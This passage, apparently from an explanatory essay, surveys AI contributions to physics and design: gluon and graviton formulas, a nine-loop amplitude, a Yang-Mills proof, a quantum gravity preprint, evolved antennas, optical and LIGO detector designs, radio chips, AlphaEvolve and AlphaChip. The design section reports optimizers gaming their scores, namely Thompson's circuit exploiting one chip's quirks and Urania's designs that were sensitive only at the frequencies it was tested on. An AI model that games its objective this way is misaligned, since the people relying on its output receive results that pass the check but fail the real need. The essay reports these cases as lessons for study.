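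This is true but proves less than it seems to. Quantum mechanics did not change how people predict the path of a thrown ball, but it still gave them transistors and lasers, because it applied inside atoms, where nobody had tested the old laws. Ordinary matter is made of atoms, so the old physics was already failing to explain everyday things in 1900. Physicists could not explain why copper conducts electricity and glass doesn't, or why hot iron glows red before it glows white.

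Carroll has the stronger argument about where physics remains untested. Nobody can point to an everyday phenomenon that contradicts known physics. Many such phenomena are too complicated to calculate exactly, so the approximations could in principle conceal a small failure, but simple systems test the same laws very precisely. For the magnetism of a single electron, theory and measurement agree to about one part in a trillion. Such tests would miss a force that appeared only for particular arrangements of many particles. Carroll lists this as a loophole, giving the example of a force produced by a brain but not by a cantaloupe made of the same particles. He knows of no careful study of the idea and sees little reason to pursue it.

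In 1998, after the Standard Model was complete in outline, physicists found good evidence that neutrinos have mass, which the original model did not include. This was a small revolution in physics, but no engineer had to change a design because of it.

### What might still escape

Carroll's argument is about the particles that make up everyday things, but engineers could also use others. Dark matter is an obvious candidate, since the universe contains about five times as much of it as ordinary matter. But astronomers' estimates of its density in our neighbourhood imply that the Earth contains only about 600 grams of it at any moment, and nobody has captured any.

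Strong gravity is out of reach for a different reason. Making a black hole from the Earth would require squeezing it to the size of a marble. Known physics may fail inside black holes and in the first moments of the universe, and proposals for faster-than-light travel also need extreme curvature of spacetime.

Particles from very high energies are a more interesting possibility. Carroll dismisses heavy stable particles because they must be rare, but uranium-235 is rare too, and engineers concentrate it. Some theories that unify the forces predict magnetic monopoles, particles with a single magnetic pole. In the early 1980s physicists calculated that a monopole of this kind could make nearby protons decay and release most of their energy, while the monopole itself would not be used up. A handful of monopoles would be a remarkable power source. Nobody has confirmed finding one, and they would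 be far too heavy for any accelerator to make. Using them for power is an outside chance, but Carroll's argument doesn't rule it out.

The largest gap is the collective behaviour of ordinary matter, which Carroll never claimed to cover. Electrons in a cold metal can move together without resistance. Explaining this required no new particle or force, but physicists had no good theory of it until 1957, 46 years after Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity. Hospital scanners now depend on superconducting magnets. The materials that Bednorz and Müller found in 1986 superconduct at much higher temperatures, and decades later physicists were still arguing about why. An AI system that settled the argument would have produced a new physical theory in the ordinary sense without changing the Standard Model, and that theory might help designers choose which elements to combine.

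## What AI has produced in theoretical physics

AI's best-known work in theoretical physics is in the mathematics of particles and gravity. Early programs rediscovered known laws. By late 2026, newer systems had produced original formulas, a record calculation, long proofs and one proposal for a quantum theory of gravity.

### Laws found a second time

In 2020 Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark of MIT published AI Feynman, a program for symbolic regression, which means finding a formula that fits a table of numbers. They made tables from 100 equations in Richard Feynman's physics lectures, and the program recovered all 100. Eureqa, an older program, recovered 71.

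There are too many possible formulas to try them all, so AI Feynman simplifies the problem first. Suppose a table lists the gravitational force between two objects, along with their masses and positions. The formula must give an answer in units of force, which rules out most ways of combining the numbers. Moving both objects a metre to the left leaves the force unchanged, so the program can replace their six coordinates with three differences. After a few steps like this, the rest of the formula is short enough to find by trial and error.

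Udrescu and Tegmark knew that each table contained a law and which quantities it involved. In 2026 researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi used AI to recover known patterns among particles from data of the 1950s and 1960s, a task closer to real physics. Work like this tests a method, but physicists learn nothing new about nature from it, and the people who set it up know in hindsight which data matter.

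Language models can find known results with less preparation. In 2025 the black hole specialist Alex Lupsasca gave GPT-5 Pro the topic of one of his papers, about a hidden symmetry in the equations for disturbed black holes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI builds 'AI for Science' team to advance computational discovery*, the model found the symmetry in about half an hour with very little setup. Lupsasca had thought AI was far from matching human researchers, but he changed his mind and joined OpenAI.

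It is sometimes hard to tell a rediscovery from a discovery. In late 2025 the physicist Steve Hsu announced that he had published the first theoretical physics article whose main idea came from a language model, GPT-5. The article, in *Physics Letters B*, examines whether a modified quantum theory, in which possible states no longer simply add together, could be compatible with special relativity. Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London objected in a blog post, *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), that physicists had known the answer for 35 years. After a closer reading, he decided that the AI's method was also misguided. In *AI's First Physics Paper*, the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri called the central idea neat and said he would have been impressed if one of his graduate students had come up with it, but he agreed that the paper had problems and that the AI had gaps in its knowledge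 of earlier work.

### A formula for gluons

In January 2026, Lupsasca's former teacher Andrew Strominger brought OpenAI a harder problem about the scattering amplitudes of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use an amplitude, which is usually a complex number, to calculate how likely a collision is to have a particular outcome. The simplest approximation, called tree level, leaves out extra particles that briefly appear and disappear.

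Each gluon spins in one of two directions relative to its motion, called plus and minus. The textbook argument that the tree-level amplitude is zero when one gluon is minus and all the others are plus assumes that the particles' momenta have no special alignment. Strominger, Lupsasca, Alfredo Guevara and David Skinner identified an alignment, which they call half-collinear, where the argument fails. They wanted a formula for the amplitude with any number of gluons.

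Physicists worked out the cases up to six gluons by hand. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) describes the results as very complicated, which is normal in this field. Calculating a process with four gluons generally means adding up 4 tree diagrams, while six gluons require 220 and ten require more than ten million. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the physicists' expressions, spotted a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. A more powerful internal model then worked for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it.

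A simpler example shows why the pattern alone didn't prove the formula. The sums 1, 1 + 2, 1 + 2 + 3 and so on come to 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and 21, which suggests that the sum of the first *n* whole numbers is always *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Six examples don't prove it, but adding *n* + 1 to the formula for *n* gives the formula for *n* + 1, so it holds for every number. For gluons, the corresponding step is the Berends-Giele recursion, which builds the amplitude for many particles from the amplitudes for fewer. The physicists confirmed that the gluon formula satisfies this recursion. They also checked it against the soft theorem, which describes how an amplitude must behave as one particle's energy falls to zero. The Harvard Gazette reports that they spent a week checking the solution by hand.

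Physicists had worked this way before. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor guessed a one-line formula for amplitudes with two minus gluons, and Frits Berends and Walter Giele proved it two years later. Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study, who first encountered the half-collinear processes about fifteen years ago, told OpenAI he had long suspected that computers could take over the fiddly work of finding simple formulas. Strominger thought his group might have found a clever trick the next day or might never have found one.

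The formula is new and correct, but it does not directly describe any collision an experimenter could arrange. The half-collinear alignment exists only if the momenta are complex numbers, or in a hypothetical spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space. Theorists use such settings because structure that is hard to see in ordinary spacetime can be easier to see there.

GPT-5.2 Pro needed less help with the next step. When given the gluon paper and asked for the matching result for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, it solved the problem using a theorem about counting branching paths through a network, then drafted a paper. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) appeared 19 days after the gluon announcement, and most of that time was spent confirming the derivation and writing it up. The physicists checked the formulas analytically and against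 known limits. They also found that the amplitudes respect a symmetry that Roger Penrose discovered in classical gravity about fifty years ago.

OpenAI called this a small step towards reconciling gravity with quantum mechanics. The step is small because the work covers only tree-level calculations, which leave out loops, and the infinities that make quantum gravity hard arise only in calculations with loops.

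### Nine loops

Loops are corrections for extra particles that appear briefly and vanish. When a force is weak, each additional loop refines the answer, like adding a decimal place, but the work grows exponentially. Most calculations stop at two or three loops, and even the most precise predictions in particle physics use only five.

Theorists go further in a simplified theory called planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills. It is related to the theory of the strong force but has so much extra symmetry that some hard calculations become possible, though nobody thinks it describes real particles. Lance Dixon of the SLAC laboratory in California and his collaborators calculated one of its six-particle amplitudes to three loops in 2011 and eight in 2023, and then got stuck. Matt von Hippel included nine loops in his August 2026 challenge to AI companies because he expected the size of the calculation to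 be the obstacle. He explains in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), a guest post for Anthropic, that he wanted to see a language model do something that looked out of reach even though researchers knew in principle how to do it.

Two physicists at Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5.1, a publicly available model, a one-sentence statement of the problem, then mostly told it to keep going and asked for a report every few hours. Claude used the bootstrap, a method that Dixon's group had developed. It starts with every function that could be the answer, then removes those that break some physical requirement until one is left. ITHome's *Anthropic Claude 刷新物理学世界纪录* compares this process to a sudoku.

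Claude did the calculation by two methods. In one, the usual procedure would have produced a system of equations with 1.85 million unknowns, too large for the computer's memory. Claude guessed part of the answer from a known symmetry between two quantities in the theory, and this and other symmetries cut the unknowns to about 76,000. It solved the equations in whole numbers, so there were no rounding errors. On a single slice, the final answer has more than 30 billion terms, compared with 1.67 billion at eight loops. The two methods gave more than 100,000 non-zero coefficients, and all of them agreed, according to *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (张, 2026).

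Dixon received the result on 1 September and spent two weeks confirming it. His group already had the tools, because they had been training a small neural network to predict higher loops and needed a way to check its predictions. A wrong sign anywhere would have made the answer wrong. He remarked that Claude was also checking all of his work in the process.

In *It Got to My Field*, a post on his blog, von Hippel wrote that the problem came with a clear procedure, which Dixon's group had refined over several papers, and that good AI systems can now carry out long procedures reliably. He had not seen Claude's logs, and Anthropic paid him for his time, but Dixon's confirmation doesn't rely on trusting him or Anthropic. A group in Beijing led by Song He published the core data up to nine loops on 17 September. GPT-6 had helped them with some of the constraints, but people had designed the calculation.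 The record would therefore probably have been broken that month without Claude, though with more human effort.

Running the Python code for one of the routes cost about 100 dollars, for roughly a week on 96 processors. Claude accounted for the rest, at least 90 percent of the bill.

### Proofs about theories that physicists already use

Physicists calculate the effects of the strong force by replacing space and time with a grid of points, then repeating the calculation on finer grids. This has not worked for the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity. The weak force acts only on left-handed particles, which spin in a particular direction relative to their motion, and a simple grid gives each of them an unwanted right-handed partner. Later methods remove the partner but leave more than one way to add up the particles' contributions, and a bad choice breaks the symmetry the theory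 depends on.

Martin Lüscher solved this problem in 1998 for forces of the same mathematical type as electromagnetism. In autumn 2026 Nathaniel Craig used GPT-6 Astra, the model that had solved all but one of the TheoPhysEval problems, to extend the solution to other forces, including those of the Standard Model. Craig, a particle theorist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, was spending a year at OpenAI.

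Peter Woit's *AI and Chiral Fermions* quotes a passage in which Craig writes that Astra was essential. Craig proposed the strategy and refined it over several rounds with Astra and outside experts, until Astra produced the proof. He and his colleagues then proposed tests, including some in Lean, and Astra carried them out. Woit notes that Craig had apparently never published on grid methods and is not a mathematician, so the AI supplied skills that he lacked. Woit also counted nearly 60 references in the paper to earlier proposals, but found only three other papers since Lüscher's that pursued the same approach.

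Craig's result gives the theory of the weak force a more rigorous mathematical basis. It does not change the predictions for any experiment, because physicists already had approximate methods that work well for a force this weak.

OpenAI's largest physics result is of the same kind. Yang-Mills theory, which Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed in 1954, supplies the equations for three of the four known forces. It agrees extremely well with experiments, but nobody had proved that the equations define a consistent quantum theory as the grid spacing shrinks to zero. Proving this is half of one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. The other half is proving the mass gap, meaning that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.

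On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had proved existence. According to the announcement, quoted in Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, the written proof dates from 9 September and the Lean version from 16 October. OpenAI gave the material to five physicists, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, who withheld it until they had checked it. The outside experts explain the results and receive the academic credit, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. An advisory group of mathematicians called for the proof's immediate release.

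The physicists declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. Their main task was to confirm that the Lean code, about a million lines long, states the problem they had in mind, because a computer can check a proof's steps but not whether it proves the intended theorem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary language. The proof extends Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, called the proof a very important milestone but doubted that it would change how physicists work. He guessed that a proof of the mass gap was still far off.

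In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit objects that OpenAI's proof shows only what the official statement calls weak existence. The statement, which he quotes, excludes this unless the proof also establishes properties of the resulting theory. As an analogy, the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on has no limit, but taking every other term gives a sequence that has one, either 1 or −1 depending on the choice. A general theorem guarantees that such a choice exists for every bounded sequence of numbers, but does not identify the limit. Woit argues that OpenAI's proof similarly shows that some sequence of approximations approaches a quantum theory as the grid gets finer, but establishes too little about that theory to meet the prize conditions.

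OpenAI described its theories as interacting, which would rule out the trivial case, a limit in which the particles do not affect one another. The theorem is therefore a real advance on Balaban's work, but it does not amount to half a Millennium Prize without the further properties required by the official problem statement.

Woit also objected to how OpenAI described the rest of the work. The announcement claimed a proof for "a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics". The theory turned out to be a version of SU(5), which merges the Standard Model's three forces into one, without a Higgs field. The Higgs field gives electrons and several other particles their mass in the Standard Model, so a theory without it cannot describe the known particles. Even the simplest complete version of SU(5) disagrees with experiment, because it implies that protons decay faster than measurements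 from detectors such as Super-Kamiokande allow. OpenAI also announced a proof for the theory of quarks and gluons, but Woit found nothing in it about protons or why quarks never appear alone, which are the things a physicist would most like to derive.

In *Yang-Mills Exists*, von Hippel makes a better case for caring about such proofs. He accepts that nobody seriously doubted the theory, but argues that once mathematicians have stated a physical theory in Lean, AI systems can practise on it and receive automatic corrections, as they do in pure mathematics. Many disputes in quantum gravity are partly mathematical. Critics of loop quantum gravity, a theory in which space itself comes in tiny units, say that it cannot produce a smooth universe like ours, and its supporters disagree. If both sides agreed on the theory's axioms, a proof might settle the dispute without an experiment.

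### A quantum theory of gravity

*An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (2026) proposes a candidate theory of quantum gravity. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who works at Stanford University and for Altman's company, OpenAI, posted it on 25 November, fourteen months after Altman asked Deutsch about an AI that worked out quantum gravity. Chandrasekaran thanks GPT-6 Astra for helping to develop several of the calculations and proofs over many months. This work used about 400 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That is roughly the length of 3,000 novels, though such totals usually include a lot of text that the model reads more than once.

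Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that in an earlier project on black holes, Chandrasekaran chose the question, set the physical assumptions and judged which answers mattered, while AI agents calculated, explored alternatives and reviewed the arguments. If he worked the same way on the quantum gravity theory, a physicist posed the questions that Astra answered.

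The usual approach treats gravity as small ripples on a fixed spacetime and calculates in powers of *G*, Newton's constant, which sets the strength of gravity. The results contain infinities that nobody can remove. Chandrasekaran argues that some of them come from expanding in powers of *G* too early. The following integral is much simpler than anything in his preprint but behaves similarly:

$$\int_1^\infty \frac{dk}{k\,(1+Gk)} = \ln\left(1+\frac{1}{G}\right)$$

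If *G* is 0.01, the answer is about 4.6. Expanding the fraction in powers of *G* before integrating gives the terms 1/*k*, −*G*, *G*²*k* and so on, and the integral of each is infinite. Chandrasekaran calculates the amplitude for a pair of gravitons to appear and vanish, and gets a finite result because he doesn't expand first. Expanding first gives an infinity of the same type as the integral of 1/*k*.

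To avoid assuming a fixed spacetime, Chandrasekaran works with a limited region called a causal diamond. Two flashes of light, one some time after the other, define the diamond, which contains every event that light from the first flash could reach in time to influence the second. Its boundary consists of light rays spreading from the first flash and light rays converging on the second. Einstein's equations restrict what can happen on this boundary. He solves those restrictions with non-quantum equations and applies quantum mechanics only to the quantities that remain free to vary. He then joins diamonds together to cover a larger spacetime.

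He claims three further results. A diamond of limited size has only a finite number of distinct quantum states. Einstein's equations reappear at large scales, with the first quantum correction. And the theory gives the entropy of a large black hole, a measure of how many microscopic states are compatible with its outward appearance:

$$S = \frac{A}{4\ell_P^2} + \frac{106}{45}\ln\frac{A}{4\ell_P^2}$$

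Here *A* is the area of the black hole's surface and *ℓ_P* is the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres.

Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking found the main term of the black hole entropy formula in the 1970s, and rival theories can also reproduce it. Strominger and Cumrun Vafa derived it from string theory for a special class of black holes in 1996, and loop quantum gravity gives it after physicists adjust one constant. The small second term is a harder test, which a new theory could easily have failed. Ashoke Sen calculated its coefficient by a different method in 2012 and noted that loop quantum gravity seemed to give a different answer. Chandrasekaran's figure agrees with Sen's, but Sen's was already published, so the match is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been.

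No measurement was involved either. For a black hole as heavy as the Sun, the main term is about 10⁷⁷ and the correction is about 420, and nobody has measured even the main term.

The preprint attracted harsh reviews within days. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*, Oppenheim wrote that it does not come close to a quantum theory of gravity and solves none of the serious problems. He had also asked Claude to review it, and Claude listed a dozen or so faults, which need checking just as the preprint does. Xataka notes that Oppenheim defends a rival theory, which is a reason to examine his arguments more closely but not to dismiss them.

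A reviewer whom the Russian technology site iXBT does not name makes a more specific criticism, about coordinates. In general relativity, the laws must be the same however anyone labels points in space and time, and quantum versions of the theory often lose this symmetry. The reviewer complains that Chandrasekaran adopts it as an axiom and does not prove that a consistent theory satisfying all his axioms exists. The assumption matters because he uses the symmetry to show that a diamond has finitely many states. An appendix does argue that his starting equations satisfy a set of axioms for quantum gravity, but specialists will have to decide whether that argument is complete. The reviewer adds that solving Einstein's restrictions before applying quantum rules might not lead to a unique theory, because other ways of solving them might lead to different ones.

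Chandrasekaran acknowledges gaps in the preprint. It describes gravity only in space without matter, and he notes in a footnote that one step in the argument that a diamond has any states is heuristic, meaning plausible but unproved. He hasn't supplied a Lean proof, so readers must check the steps themselves.

Other critics made broader objections. Woit called the preprint worthless because he has seen thousands of papers make similar claims and none has worked out. That is a sensible reason to expect failure, but it would apply equally to a correct paper. The Chicago astrophysicist Hontas Farmer said that the preprint overlaps with many published ideas and contains no testable hypothesis. Kajuri, again more generous, was struck by how much work it contains and thought that work would have taken years before AI.

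Kajuri's point probably matters more for the future than what happens to this preprint. If a physicist with an AI system can develop a candidate theory in months, the surplus of theories over data will grow. Von Hippel doubts that technical skill was ever the obstacle. Before the preprint appeared, he wrote that quantum gravity depends on which unattractive assumptions a physicist is willing to accept. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) suggests that a responsible announcement would describe a proposed theory that agrees with known physics and makes predictions experiments could test. Chandrasekaran can claim at most to have proposed a theory that agrees with known physics.

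### Which requests AI has met

AI systems have clearly produced new equations within accepted frameworks at physicists' request. The gluon formula is the best example, because physicists wanted it, couldn't find it, and could prove it correct once they had it. The graviton formula and the nine-loop amplitude are also examples. Craig's result and the Yang-Mills proof are closely related contributions, since they are theorems about accepted theories.

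None of these results gives experimenters a new number to measure, partly because of the problems people chose. Von Hippel remarked that Anthropic had happened to pick a problem that was particularly easy to verify, and theorists naturally prefer to give an AI problems whose answers they can check with mathematics alone. The tests by Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-6 often beat the best published formula, are better evidence that AI can find equations for real measurements.

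No AI system has produced a new fundamental theory on request. Chandrasekaran's preprint is the most serious attempt so far, but even if every step is right, it is a quantum version of Einstein's theory built on principles that people supplied. Like string theory and loop quantum gravity, it remains untested. New engineering designs from AI are easier to test, because people can build them and see whether they work.

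## What AI has designed

The evidence for AI-made designs is better than the evidence for AI-made theories, at least when the designs have been built. Most of these designs come from inverse design, which starts from the desired behaviour and uses a computer to search for a structure that has it. Traditional designers instead start with a familiar structure, calculate how it will behave and adjust it until it is good enough.

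### Score, simulate, change, repeat

Suppose the household with the weak Wi-Fi signal asks for an antenna made of one wire with ten joints, each of which can bend to any of 36 angles. The engineer turns the request into a score, such as the power sent towards the attic minus a penalty if the wire sticks out of the router's case. A simulator solves the equations of electromagnetism for one shape and works out its score. The program then bends a joint, simulates the new shape and keeps it if the score rises. It repeats this thousands of times, and then somebody builds the best shape and measures the signal in the attic.

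The joints allow about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ shapes, so a simulator that tested a thousand a second would need more than 100,000 years to try them all. Making small changes and keeping only those that improve the score is much quicker, but the search can get stuck at a shape that every small change makes worse, even though a much better one exists. Simulated annealing can avoid this by occasionally accepting a worse shape, less often as the search goes on. An evolutionary algorithm can also avoid it by keeping a population of shapes and producing new ones by altering and combining the best.

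Engineers have done this for decades without machine learning. But *Advancing statistical learning and artificial intelligence in nanophotonics inverse design* points out that a classical search usually starts each new design without using the results from earlier ones. A neural network trained on many simulated designs can apply what it learned to new ones. Language models can now also suggest design changes.

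NASA used an evolutionary algorithm to design antennas for the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission, which flew in 2006. The resulting antenna looked like a bent paperclip. Gregory Hornby, Jason Lohn and their colleagues reported that a pair of evolved antennas was 93 percent efficient, compared with 38 percent for a conventional pair. When mission planners changed the satellites' orbit, the first evolved antenna was no longer suitable, and the team had a replacement ready in about a month.

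Ten years earlier, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex had used the same kind of algorithm without a simulator. He wanted a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one, and scored each candidate by testing it on a real chip whose connections software can rearrange. After several thousand generations, one circuit did this almost perfectly, without the clock an engineer would have used to time the signals. Some of its cells had no connection to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson disabled them. It apparently relied on stray electrical effects in that particular piece of silicon. The same configuration worked less well on another part of the chip, and the circuit was reliable only over a temperature range of about ten degrees.

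Both programs optimized the scores they were given. NASA's simulator included only properties that every copy of the antenna would share, whereas Thompson's measurements also reflected the quirks of one chip at room temperature. He later scored circuits on several chips at once, kept in different conditions, so a trick that worked on only one chip no longer earned a high score. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 such surprises, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) conclude that machine learning often delivers "what you asked for but not what you wanted".

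### Optical experiments

Mario Krenn, a physicist at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, has used computers to design quantum experiments for more than a decade. His first program, MELVIN, combined simulated lasers, crystals and mirrors to find arrangements that produced a requested quantum state. According to Scientific American, other teams have since performed some of these experiments. Krenn's group needed days or weeks to work out why one of MELVIN's arrangements worked, but could understand the output of its successor, THESEUS, almost at once. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments*, a 2020 review, describes several designs of this kind that experimenters later built, and notes that some led to new scientific concepts.

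A later program, PyTheus, produced the best-tested example. Two photons (particles of light) are entangled if they share a single quantum state, so that measurements on them agree more closely than any properties the photons already carried could explain. In 1993 Anton Zeilinger and his colleagues showed how to entangle two photons that have never interacted. They start with two entangled pairs and make a joint measurement on one photon from each, which leaves the other two entangled. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* reports that Krenn's student Soren Arlt asked PyTheus for the best way to do this. The program represented every possible experiment of a given size as a network of points and lines, then adjusted the network until its output matched the target. The arrangement it found looked nothing like Zeilinger's, and Krenn was convinced it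 was wrong.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Entangling independent particles by path identity*, built the design in Nanjing. It uses four sources, each of which occasionally emits a pair of photons, and the experimenters line up the photons' paths so that nothing reveals which source a photon came from. They count only the cases in which one photon arrives on each of four paths, which happens only when sources 1 and 2 both fire or sources 3 and 4 both fire. Every source emits its outer photon horizontally polarized, but the experimenters rotate those from sources 1 and 2 to vertical, so the two outer photons are either both vertical or both horizontal. Because nobody can tell which pair of sources fired, the outer photons are in both possibilities at once, and so are entangled.

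Wang and colleagues confirmed the entanglement with a standard test, whose result cannot exceed 2 if the photons merely carry instructions. They measured 2.27, with an error of 0.08. The state's fidelity to the ideal one was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. The design needs neither entangled pairs at the start nor Zeilinger's joint measurement. It also works when the experimenters detect only one of the two inner photons, but the fidelity then drops to 0.61, not far above the 0.5 needed to prove entanglement.

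Krenn next worked on a much larger instrument. The LIGO observatories in the United States detect gravitational waves, ripples in space and time, by bouncing laser light along two arms four kilometres long and comparing the arms' lengths. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, calculated that ten mirrors and beam splitters allow more than 100 million layouts, even before distances and reflectivities are chosen. They therefore simulated a grid of beam splitters surrounded by mirrors, where making a mirror perfectly transparent has the same effect as removing it. A program can then change the layout by gradually adjusting some of the grid's numbers (up to 187 in the smallest version), improving the design's score step by step.

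Urania, a program that designs gravitational-wave detectors, ran 1,000 searches in parallel and used about 1.5 million processor-hours, or some 170 years on one processor. The researchers compared its designs with Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors. To make the comparison fair, they first tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each range of frequencies. Urania found 50 designs that were better than the tuned Voyager. The best one for observing the aftermath of neutron-star collisions was on average 4.1 times as sensitive. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers about 69 times the volume of space, so it could detect about 69 times as many collisions.

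All of these gains come from simulation. The researchers scored each design at 100 frequencies because, with fewer, Urania produced detectors with narrow peaks of sensitivity at the frequencies tested. The main comparison left out thermal noise, the jitter of warm mirror coatings. When the researchers calculated it for three simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with very short light paths, so they raised the minimum path length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimized again. Nobody has built any of the detectors. According to *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones*, a few could be used to upgrade existing sites after successful tests.

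Rana Adhikari, who once led the team that optimized LIGO, told Quanta that he would have called one design ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. His group spent months working out that it used an extra three-kilometre ring to reduce quantum noise, an idea that Russian physicists had published decades ago but nobody had tried. He estimates that LIGO would have been 10 to 15 percent more sensitive if its builders had known about it. This is far less than a factor of four, but he was comparing the design with the existing LIGO, not with Voyager in one chosen band.

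### Radio chips

Radio chips are a better test because a factory can make them. They contain metal shapes that carry signals between transistors, and engineers normally choose these from a small stock of coils and lines. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton instead divides the area into tiles and lets a computer decide which are metal and which are empty. Simulating every pattern would take too long, so the group trained a neural network to predict how any pattern behaves. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) describes an amplifier designed this way that works from 30 to 94 gigahertz and puts out roughly 47 to 89 milliwatts. Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) reports that the group's designs are often counterintuitive but outperform traditional chips.

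At the University of Southern California, Vinay Chenna's program designs chips without a neural network. It starts from a simple spiral, flips tiles at random on up to seven metal layers, runs a full simulation after each flip and undoes any change that doesn't help. Tower Semiconductor, a commercial manufacturer, has made the chips with its standard process. Gruet (2026), in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, reports power amplifiers with efficiencies above 30 percent, and design times of days or two weeks instead of six months to a year. Neither Chenna nor his professor, Hossein Hashemi, who has designed such chips for nearly 30 years, can explain why the shapes work so well.

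That becomes a practical problem when a design misses its target and nobody knows which tile to change. Zhou and Sengupta (2026), in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, gave the patterns to Claude Opus 5.5 as a grid of text characters, without a calculator or other tools. It traced the connections correctly in all 22 layouts and described each as an ordinary circuit. However, it predicted features at frequencies about 16 percent too low and misjudged the intended frequency of all five designs meant for 40 gigahertz. It was more useful for repairing designs. It was given seven failing designs, with five simulations for each, and allowed to change at most 12 of the 324 tiles. It improved all seven and brought five within specification. The researchers checked the repairs in a simulator but did not make the chips.

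### Google's chips and algorithms

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, follows the same loop, using a language model to change the code. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an automatic way of scoring. The system runs and scores each version the model proposes. Only the best correct programs go back into the pool, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

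Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that one program written by its AI system, which assigns jobs to computers, had been recovering 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing capacity for over a year. Another sped up a central calculation in Google's Gemini models by 23 percent and cut their training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and the previous best in this setting, from 1969, took 49. Anyone can check the new method with algebra, but outsiders have to rely on Google's own report for the savings in its data centres.

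AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and the change had to pass checks that the circuit still gave the right answers. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that a circuit the system proposed went into the silicon of the next generation of TPUs, but gives no figure for the power or time saved. It also credits AlphaEvolve with circuits for Google's Willow quantum processor that have a tenth of the error of earlier, conventionally optimized ones.

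Deciding how to score an AI's designs can take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that expert users of AlphaEvolve spent many months working out the hidden constraints and the scores that led it to valid solutions.

Google's method for arranging the large blocks of a chip, later named AlphaChip, has caused a long argument. The blocks, mostly memory, must be placed so that the wires between them are short and uncrowded. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Google researchers reported training a neural network to place the blocks one at a time and claimed that in under six hours it matched or beat human experts on every important measure. Outside researchers led by Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the result and found that simulated annealing did better.

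Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the critics had not run the method properly. They said the critics had not first trained it on earlier chips, which gives the method its advantage, had used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, had stopped training too early and had tested on outdated chip technology. They also report that Google used AlphaChip layouts in three generations of TPU, for 10 blocks in the first and 25 in the third, and argue that Google would not spoil a multi-billion-dollar product to protect a research paper. *Nature* investigated and in 2024 published an addendum upholding the work.

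The critics then repeated the tests in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), which they have since revised. They started from the trained network that Google had released, used about ten times as many processes as before to collect training data, doubled the suggested amount of training and added chip designs in 7-nanometre technology. Simulated annealing and human experts still beat AlphaChip while using far less computing. As of November 2025, Google had not released all the data and code behind the 2021 paper.

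Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Goldie and colleagues created the method and Kahng helped create one of its rivals. The critics' tests are stronger evidence on the general claim, because anyone with the right software licences can repeat them. AlphaChip may still work well on Google's own chips, where it has more training data, but that is a much narrower claim than the one made in 2021.

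### Materials

Simulators for materials design are poorer: they can estimate the energy of a perfect crystal, but usually cannot determine how to make it or whether its atoms will settle into the predicted order.

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 should be stable. A structure counts as stable if no mixture of other known compounds with the same atoms has a lower energy. GNoME estimated the energies with a neural network, checked the promising structures with density functional theory, and used the results to train the network further. Other laboratories had made 736 of the structures independently of GNoME, which supports the predictions. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.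 Many of the listed compounds contained scarce radioactive elements.

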